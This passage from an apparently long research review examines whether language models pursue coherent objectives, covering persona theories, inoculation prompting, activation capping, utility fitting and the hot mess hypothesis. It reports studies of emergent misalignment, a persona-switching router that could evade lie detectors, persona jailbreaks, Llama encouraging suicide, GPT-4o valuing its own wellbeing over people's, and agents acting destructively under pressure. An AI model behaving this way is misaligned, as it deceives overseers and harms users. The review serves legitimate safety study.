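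The danger may be smaller in the training that companies actually do, where a model learns mostly from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using answers it had written. When given the original inoculation instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. It gave none when the instruction was harmless or opposite. But training on a model's own answers didn't help one of the other models they tested.

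Later work has examined which instructions revive the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the instructions that revive it most strongly produce internal states similar to those produced by the training instruction. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that, in a model inoculated with an invented word, several instructions containing the word increased misalignment, and negating the instruction often failed to prevent this.

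These findings are awkward for the character view, because an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters is poor evidence that the Assistant is Hitler. Marks and colleagues do allow for several Assistants, since they say post-training leaves a distribution over characters, which the conversation narrows further. But if a few innocent words can elicit a different character, a developer has to worry about every character the model can adopt and about whatever selects among them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the Assistant as a privileged persona, but notes that the "evil" persona in emergent misalignment also recurs without anyone asking for it.

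### Who is in charge of the character

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant accounts for everything a model does. They describe a range of views on where else a model's pursuit of goals might come from. The *shoggoth* view, named after a monster in horror fiction, is at one end of the range. On this view, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask that it could take off. The *operating system* view is at the other end. On this view, the network runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program, and all the goals belong to the characters it runs. Post-training may add simple features such as a content filter, but no new agent.

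An *actor* would be another humanlike persona that plays the Assistant and might change the role to serve its own goals, much as an actor playing Hamlet could have the prince call for higher wages for actors. There might also be no other persona behind the Assistant, only a *narrative*. If the model is in effect writing a story about a helpful machine that slowly becomes corrupt, the Assistant may be sincere today, with no plan to change, and still become corrupt later.

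The *router* is a halfway case. Suppose a company trains a model to keep people talking. The model might learn to keep several personas ready, estimate from each message whether the user is getting bored, and switch persona when boredom looks likely. Let there be four personas, and let each user enjoy only one of them. A user who meets the wrong persona will leave unless the model notices the boredom and switches in time, which it manages 80% of the time. With no switching, a quarter of users stay. With switching, the proportion is

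$$\tfrac14\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3) \approx 74\%.$$

None of the four personas needs to care whether users keep talking. One may want only to discuss history and another only to tell jokes. Yet the system as a whole reliably promotes longer conversations, so by that standard it has an objective, and an auditor who interviewed each persona in turn would not find it.

A router could deceive people in the same way. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would truthfully say that he doesn't know. One commenter proposes checking whether a detector trained on the internal signs of a lying persona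 would also catch the switch. It might well miss it, since neither persona is lying.

The router that Marks and colleagues describe is crude compared with the personas. Its goal would be easy to guess from the training, it might stop working in unfamiliar situations, and everything the model wrote would still come from some persona. But they agree with a commenter that there could be any degree of sophistication between a simple router and a shoggoth. The inoculation experiments also suggest that training can make the choice of persona depend on unintended cues.

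### A coin that favours the Assistant

Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences show up in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decided between two tasks. Heads meant working out the probability that two dice add up to 7, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. Since the user was supposed to be writing the line, a good predictor should have treated heads and tails as equally likely. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1%, and something else the rest.

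They repeated this with five tasks that the model tends to prefer and five that it tends to avoid. They paired each preferred task with each avoided one and wrote two versions of each pairing, swapping which task went with heads, for a total of 50 messages. The swap ruled out a bias toward the word "heads". Claude Sonnet 4.5 again gave a much higher probability to the outcome paired with the preferred task, while its pre-trained version typically stayed near 50%.

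People who believe in the shoggoth can explain the bias by saying that the network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. On the narrative view, the network has learned to write stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Those who favour the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes, including other people's lines. An actor with the Assistant's tastes could also produce the bias, if it wrote the user's part too. A router is a less natural explanation, since the bias appears where there is no obvious need to choose an Assistant.

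So the result counts mainly against the strictest form of the operating-system view, on which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. It is only weak evidence of a hidden agent, because a network can write "heads" without planning to get heads, and in other tests the network seems to have no goals outside dialogues. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. They take this as evidence against a strong shoggoth, although they think their observations as a whole do little to decide between the views.

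### How firmly the model stays in character

Even if there is nothing behind the Assistant character, a model may stop playing it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant inside three models with public weights, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under several different instructions. They also recorded each model's answers as itself, the default Assistant. They then averaged the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes as it produces text, over the answers to get one point for each role and one for the default Assistant. The Assistant axis is the direction from the average of the role points to the default Assistant's point.

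The direction associated with the Assistant in the network's activations lay close to the main direction along which the roles differed. Reviewers and consultants were near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. In pre-trained versions of two models, pushing the activations towards the Assistant's end made the text sound more like a helpful professional's. This fits the claim that post-training builds the Assistant out of characters the network already has.

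Lu and colleagues studied how the position changes during a conversation by having other AI models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models stayed near the Assistant's end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama ended up encouraging thoughts of suicide.

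Lu and colleagues call this *persona drift*, but the current message seems to matter more than a gradual loss of character. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous answer. In one conversation, the user first told Qwen to play an information broker who dealt in insider trading. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen returned to the Assistant's range and refused the next harmful question in half of its attempts.

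Moving away from the Assistant's end of the axis made harmful answers more likely, but position on the axis predicted them imperfectly. Its correlation with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was 0.39 to 0.52. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*. Let *h* be the activations at one layer of the network, *v* the Assistant axis with length 1, and τ a minimum position along it. The method replaces *h* with

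$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the current position is 3, the method adds 2 in the direction of the Assistant. If the position is 7, nothing changes.

They tested capping on 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by giving the model a new persona. Without capping, these prompts got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the harmful question was asked alone. Capping 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. In the replayed conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama identified the danger.

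A 60% cut from rates that high would still leave about 26% to 35% of the attacks working. Lu and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same tests they report, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. None of the three models tested was a frontier model or used the extended reasoning that newer models rely on. Capping also only holds a model near its default character, so if post-training has given the Assistant bad values, capping will preserve them.

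### Writing the character down

Someone therefore has to decide what the character should be. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, telling a model to act a part works surprisingly well but isn't stable, whereas character training is meant to build traits, values and manner into the weights. Anthropic's most ambitious attempt to specify a character is its constitution for Claude. In the company's early work on training models with written principles, the constitution was a short list of those principles. The current one is about 80 pages long and describes a personality as well as limits on behaviour.

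Marks and colleagues see the constitution as an attempt to create a kind of character that hardly exists in the training text. Stories about AI are full of machines like HAL 9000 and the Terminator, and the Assistant may take after them. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, presumably learned from writing about dangerous AI. A good AI would also need traits that few human characters have, such as comfort with being switched off or with working alongside many copies of itself. Anthropic suggests designing better role models and adding them to the training data. Marks and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave better, and descriptions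 of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

On this view, a developer should also judge an answer by what kind of character would give it. Suppose a company wants its model to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to say that it has no instructions would protect them, but that answer is a lie, and the Assistant may become a character who lies about other things. Training it to say that it can't reveal its instructions avoids this. Similarly, a warm and friendly Assistant that always denies having feelings might come across as someone hiding them.

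A constitution can fail to produce the character it describes. Where it gives no guidance or contradicts itself, other parts of the training will shape the character. For example, people who rate answers one at a time may prefer the more agreeable answer each time, and so produce a flatterer that none of them would have chosen. A model may also learn what the constitution says it should do without becoming a character who wants to do it. Such a model would behave like the intended character in the cases the constitution covers, but could behave differently in others.

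### Whether heavier training will leave a character to align

Marks and colleagues find it plausible that their account will stay as useful as it has been as training scales up, and also plausible that it will become much less useful. Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on, so training can create goal-directed behaviour that has nothing to do with personas. Marks and colleagues expect language models to rely on personas because pre-training has already supplied them, and adapting them is easier than building something new. But the more reinforcement learning developers add, the more chance there is that it will build something new.

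The evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training text, and another in which small models seemed to acquire a real ability to solve hard chess puzzles. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had no sense that personas became a worse guide to behaviour over the year, though they don't offer a measurement.

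One commenter, drawing on the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the Assistant to survive heavy training in a distorted form. If an AI earns more reward when honesty doesn't get in its way, its concept of honesty may change until a convenient falsehood no longer counts as a lie. The AI may start gathering information and resources to be helpful and end up pursuing them for their own sake. The goals would still belong to the Assistant, but it would no longer resemble any character in the pre-training text. One of the post's authors compares this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share an ancestral structure but have become very different from each other.

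A constitution is written in human words, and it constrains an AI only as long as the AI's concepts stay close to what those words mean to people. If those concepts drifted, the problem would be much like the one Taylor sees in translating values into a new ontology. Reasoning about the Assistant as if it were a person would also become less reliable, even if the underlying model had no goals of its own.

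Later tests haven't settled the matter. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple detector could read emotional content from a network's activations equally well before and after post-training, and takes this as direct support for the idea that post-training reuses what pre-training built. But the result doesn't rule out that post-training also builds something new. The post also warns that researchers may find it easier to interpret what a network has carried over from pre-training than what it has learned since, which would make its evidence look stronger than it is.

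A more direct test would use checkpoints saved during one model's reinforcement learning. Researchers could repeat the coin experiment on each checkpoint and measure how well its position on the Assistant axis predicts its behavior. If the coin became more biased over training while the axis predicted behavior less accurately, that would suggest that goals were forming outside the character.

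## Can one objective summarise what a model does?

Each of the four views makes claims about what a system values. Researchers usually test such claims by inferring an objective from the system's behaviour. This is difficult because behaviour depends on both the system's objective and how it pursues that objective, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

### Different objectives behind the same behaviour

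Suppose the cleaning robot goes to the kitchen whenever the door is open. A keen robot would do this because it gives a clean kitchen 3 points and picks the highest-scoring option. A perverse robot would do it because it gives a clean kitchen −3 points and picks the lowest-scoring option. An indifferent robot would do it because a fixed rule sends it there, without any scoring. All three would behave the same way, so an owner could not tell them apart by watching them.

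Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They split an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The keen, perverse and indifferent robots correspond, in that order, to the pairs

$$(p_g,\ R_\pi),\qquad (-p_g,\ -R_\pi),\qquad (p_\pi,\ 0).$$

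The planner $p_g$ picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and $-p_g$ picks the one with the lowest. $R_\pi$ gives 1 to each action the policy takes and 0 to every other action, much like the all-purpose utility function that any behaviour maximises. The planner $p_\pi$ produces the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Since such a planner exists for every policy, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer wouldn't help.

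When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the reward function. They proved that these degenerate explanations are all close to the shortest possible, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. This is because any explanation of the behaviour contains enough information to compute the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. It also takes very little code to put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function, so every sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the agent dislikes everything it seems to like and reliably chooses what it dislikes.

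They also argue, without claiming a proof, that the right explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. For some machines, the true explanation is close to the shortest. A chess program's moves, for example, come from a short search procedure and a short goal. In such cases, preferring simpler explanations doesn't count against the true one, though it still isn't enough to identify it.

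As long as the robot stays the same, its owner can predict its behaviour equally well with any of these explanations. The explanations lead to different predictions when the planner changes. If an engineer upgrades the robots so that they always choose whatever scores highest, the keen robot will keep cleaning the kitchen, the perverse robot will avoid cleaning it, and the indifferent robot will have no reason to prefer anything. People who ask about a model's objective often want to know what a more capable version will do, so they can't ignore the difference.

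Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation can't supply. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants. Researchers commonly assume that an agent is noisily rational, meaning that it picks better options more often and errs mainly when options are close in value. This assumption rules out the perverse and indifferent robots without evidence against them. It is too strong for people, whose mistakes are systematic, and it may be too strong for language models. A developer can also inspect a model's weights and training history, evidence that the observer in the theorem doesn't have.

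### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having goals when this helps us predict it. We can then measure how much assuming a goal improves our predictions without deciding what the system really wants.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A "device" description specifies which output follows each input, and an "agent" description specifies a function that the system optimises. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each from the system's behaviour, and illustrates this with an object moving around a simple grid. Suppose the object always moves right. The rule "move right" and the goal of reaching the right-hand wall predict this equally well. But if someone puts a barrier in the way and the object goes round it, the device description needs an extra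 rule, while the agent description already predicted the detour.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function *U*, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

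*D* is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes when making it, and |*D*| is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains imaginary agents at every level of success in achieving *U*, each behaving as randomly as its level allows. The formula measures how much better the real agent's decisions can be predicted from the best-matching imaginary agent than by random guessing.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor is an imaginary agent that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score for the goal of getting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice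 between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and neither does reversing their sign. So a mouse that always runs away from cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. That would distinguish mice that like cheese from mice that dislike it, but only because the method assumes that neither kind acts against its own preferences.

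A low score doesn't show that an agent has several goals. Suppose a fickle mouse goes to the cheese on four days out of five and runs from it on the fifth. For the goal of getting cheese it scores 0.19, the same as a clumsy mouse that always wants cheese but takes a wrong turn a fifth of the time. A researcher could tell them apart by also testing the goal "get cheese, but avoid it every fifth day". The fickle mouse scores 0.69 for this goal, and the clumsy one only 0.07. A researcher might detect other objectives that depend on context in the same way, if she thinks of the right context to test.

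When nobody knows the goal, the method searches a set of possible utility functions for the one that predicts best, so the score depends on the set. If the set includes the all-purpose utility function, every policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds that researchers who try to locate goals inside a network also have trouble defining what counts as one. The score does depend on which goals are in the set, but if researchers write down a small set before they see the behaviour, those goals can still fail to predict it.

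For language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) instead measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues argue that success at a task is better evidence of ability than of goal-directedness. Suppose a model can tell which of two boxes is heavier 95% of the time, and a task requires ten such comparisons. If it used this ability fully, it would get all ten right about 60% of the time. A success rate of 30% would suggest that it wasn't fully pursuing the goal. On four tasks they designed, Everitt and colleagues found that most models weren't fully goal-directed. The shortfall is hard to interpret, since combining ten comparisons is arguably an ability in itself. It also isn't always a fault, because many ethical principles forbid using every available means to an end.

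### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to fit one utility function to the preferences of each of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they averaged over both orders of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select the pairs that seemed most informative.

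Their statistical model, a *Thurstonian* model, treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model prefers *x* to *y* is then

$$\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*.

Suppose a language model prefers A to B 80% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. If A, B and C lie on one scale and are equally noisy, each gap is 0.84 units, because Φ(0.84) is about 0.80. The gap between A and C is then 1.68 units, so the model should prefer A to C about 95% of the time. If it prefers A to C only 60% of the time, a single scale with equal noise does not describe its preferences. Perhaps the model compares A with B on price and A with C on safety.

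Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own noise, which makes the test easier to pass. With suitable values of σ, the figure for A against C could be anything from just over 80% to almost 100%. The fit is still informative because the same few numbers must account for a great many comparisons.

They found that the fit improved as models became more capable, as measured by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Larger models also gave more decisive answers and had fewer of the cycles that a money pump exploits. Deciding each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1% of them.

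In larger models, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing, was also closer to its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 election with victories by particular candidates. The models also tended to value a situation more if it was likely to lead to a good outcome. This tendency disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as a lower chance of promotion after hard work.

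In another test, models answered freely instead of choosing "A" or "B". For example, they were asked which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. So the utility function also helped predict answers to a new kind of question, but it was wrong up to 40% of the time.

Some of the fitted values are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

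### How much the fit shows

When Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on new pairs, they counted a prediction as correct if it matched the outcome that the language model chose more often. The A and C example therefore sets a stricter standard. If a language model chose A over C only 60% of the time, their test would count the prediction as correct, even though a single scale with equal noise predicts 95%. Their accuracy figures are good evidence that models have a consistent ranking, but weaker evidence that one scale captures how strong the preferences are.

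The order of the options also matters. When a model had no clear preference, it often chose the same letter whichever outcome that letter stood for. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, so they average over both orders, which turns it into a tie. In support, they show that averaging makes the utilities fit much better. Averaging is a reasonable way to look for an underlying ranking, but a user asks a question once, in one order, and the averaged utilities don't predict which letter the user will get.

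To check that the wording didn't determine the results, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the survey in seven languages, with typos, with rephrased questions, with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and in the middle of long software engineering tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all these versions.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, are much more sceptical about surveys of language models. They tested three assumptions behind research on whether models share the values of particular cultures. The first is that the results reflect the model and not the survey's design, including its wording and format. The second is that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. The third is that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a chosen culture. They concluded that survey methods have significant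 limitations and need systematic checks for robustness.

These results can be reconciled. When a set includes outcomes as different as a devastating asteroid impact and the gift of a horse, almost any wording of the question will leave their order unchanged. The correlation over the whole set can therefore be high even if many pairs of closely ranked outcomes switch order. Questions about cultural values, or about lives in one country against lives in another, are more likely to involve such close comparisons.

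The exchange rates are especially sensitive to changes in the fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving *N* lives in a country with the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate at which the model would trade lives between them is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. A change of wording that halved the difference between $b_1$ and $b_2$ would cut a rate of 10 to about 3. So the survey might correctly find that GPT-4o favours one group but badly misestimate by how much.

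One of the survey's own findings also counts against a single *stable* objective. When GPT-4o chose between \$1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of money falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. People discount in a similar way. Suppose an agent values a sum at its amount divided by 1 + 0.2*t* after a delay of *t* months. Then \$1,500 in 18 months is worth \$326 today and \$1,000 in 12 months is worth \$294, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, the \$1,000 is available at once and the \$1,500 is worth only \$682, so the agent takes the \$1,000 instead. The curve fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicts this kind of reversal, but nobody observed one because the survey asked only about delays from the present.

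Narrower economic choices may fit a utility function better. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster checked models' choices against six standard conditions, including transitivity and indifference to irrelevant alternatives. The choices depended on the economic content of the options and not on irrelevant features, and the results broadly supported treating models as agents with stable preferences. But *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that estimates of what a model would pay shifted systematically when the prompt described the user or the user's past choices. This need not be a defect, since an assistant that books a trip should consider what the traveller likes, but it means that the objective that predicts the booking is partly the traveller's.

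### Recovering the reward from a trained model

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that the agent is at least roughly maximising it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that uses people's ratings. They recovered reward models that approximated the original training objective. The recovered rewards often worked as well as the original, or better, for reducing toxic language.

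This is useful evidence that some of what training rewarded is visible in a model's outputs. But the researchers were looking for an objective that someone had deliberately trained into the model, in a narrow area where they could check the answer. A function that scores toxicity doesn't predict how the same model will handle a tax return. Joselowitz and colleagues also found that the results depended on the model's size, and that more than one reward function could explain the same outputs. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a better algorithm alone can't remove this ambiguity.

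### Choosing a task and then having to do it

When a model says it would prefer a kayak, its answer has no real consequences because it will never receive one. Economists distinguish such *stated* preferences from *revealed* preferences, which they infer from choices that do have real consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start work on whichever they chose. The tasks included sorting lists, answering Quora questions, and doing professional work from nine sectors of the economy.

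The models showed clear preferences. They were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. Wang and colleagues estimate that the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. They think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

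On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67), which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding. However, some weaker models strongly favoured whichever option was listed first, or whichever was listed second, and this alone produces cycles. Without those models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the Quora questions and to a statistically insignificant −0.25 on the professional tasks. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all models included, because they consider choices that depend on position incoherent whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues would call many of the same choices ties. Part of the reported growth in coherence may therefore depend on whether a habit of answering "A" counts as inconsistency or indifference.

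Models' preferences in one setting sometimes carried over to another. Wang and colleagues let models write about anything, then wrote questions that would call for similar writing. The models nearly always chose these questions over ones that people had asked. But what a model did when free to choose depended on whether it had tools. Of 400 essays on freely chosen subjects, 84% were contemplative, and the most common subjects were memory and attention. With access to a computer, the models chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read news about astronomy.

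### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

If a fitted utility function describes a model's objective, the model might do better work for a reward with high utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first fitted utilities by Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these predicted 94.4% of the models' choices on new pairs. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as a policy or saving lives in a certain country. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other models compared the entries from the two versions and judged which was better,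 without seeing the promise.

The researchers ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt. The table gives the share of decided contests won by the version named first.

| Comparison | Share won |
|---|---:|
| Reward the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
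| Harmful cause as the reward, against no stated reward | 40.5% |

The preferred reward made no detectable difference, since the uncertainty range around 51.2% includes 50%. The models wrote better when asked to make an effort, and the judges could tell. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate it.

Their conclusion about prediction is sound, because the fitted utilities did not predict the quality of the work. But the models may still have preferences. A conscientious translator may care a great deal which charities clients support and still translate equally well for every client. The models did write worse when success would fund something harmful, so a promised consequence can affect the work, at least if it is the kind that training teaches models to avoid. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama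 and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Whether preferences carry over to conflicts

Many decisions involve conflicting aims, and a survey that measures each aim separately may miss how a model trades them off. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games in which a player's own interest conflicts with the group's. In one, players draw on a shared resource that can run out. The researchers described each model's preferences with weights on its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment.

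Their statistical model also allowed for poor play. A player could discount the future, look only one step ahead, repeat its last move out of habit, choose imprecisely, or sometimes act at random, so a greedy move might come from poor planning instead of selfishness. These limits on how a player can go wrong are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and they rule out a player that wants the opposite of what it chooses. If the models make other kinds of mistakes, the fitted weights will be wrong.

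Abels and colleagues estimated AI models' preferences from 15 standard economic tests, but those preferences didn't consistently predict how the AI models played games. When the researchers fitted their own model of the choices to one game, it kept some predictive value in the others. So something in how the AI models chose carried over between games, but the standard tests didn't capture it.

Other comparisons also find a gap between what models say and what they do, although the choice of method affects its size, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) discusses. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang and colleagues found that different models state almost identical values but often act against them. According to Wang and colleagues, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), by Yamin and colleagues, found that models' revealed preferences were only moderately coherent. The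 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents. In stress tests set in fictional companies, models that did well on tests of moral judgement could act destructively when their goals conflicted or others put pressure on them.

### One network with opposite preferences

All these studies fit an objective to a model in a particular role, but the same network can play many roles. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of both Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that predicted which of two tasks the model would choose. In Gemma, they could change the choice by pushing the activations along that direction. The direction also predicted and steered the choices of other personas, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the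 reverse of the Assistant's.

This suggests that the personas share some machinery for forming preferences, and that the active persona determines what the network prefers. An objective fitted to the Assistant would then be a poor guide to the network as a whole, because many of its predictions would be backwards if a prompt brought out the evil persona. This is what the persona view would lead us to expect, since it holds that the objective belongs to the character.

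A single objective can therefore predict a good deal about a model in a fixed role. It predicts most answers to new questions of the kind used to fit it, many free-form answers to related questions, and some of the model's behaviour in similar games. No one has shown that it predicts how well a model works, how it acts under pressure as an agent, or what it prefers as a different persona. An objective fitted to a model's good behaviour is also weak evidence that the model has good aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a capable system with other aims may behave well because doing so is useful to it. The fitted objective would look the same for as long as good behaviour remained useful to the system.

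## Do capable models go wrong consistently or erratically?

No fitted objective predicts everything a model does, and the model's failures matter most for safety. When a model does something its users didn't want, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have done something it wouldn't repeat on a second attempt. Researchers have tried to measure which kind of failure is more common, and whether the balance changes as models become more capable.

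### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned an assumption behind many fears about superintelligent AI, that a more intelligent machine will pursue its goals more consistently. He pointed out that people are the most intelligent animals, yet their goals conflict and change over time, and they often sabotage themselves. When language models misbehave, what they do is often ill-considered and depends on small details of the prompt or on chance, and it rarely seems to serve some other definite goal. He therefore proposed the *hot mess* theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

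Sohl-Dickstein tested this with a small survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a later paper he co-wrote, describes the design. Four people listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group was asked to judge how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his hypothesis. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike.

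The survey measured opinions, and the six people who ranked coherence disagreed widely. Critics also think the question confused coherence with simplicity. A thermostat fits a simple utility function because it does only one thing, while a large company does thousands, so the ranking may be of simplicity instead. The list of institutions is also a problem, because an organisation can become well known by being clever or by being well coordinated. Famous organisations that lack one of these qualities will therefore usually have the other, even if the two are unrelated among organisations in general.

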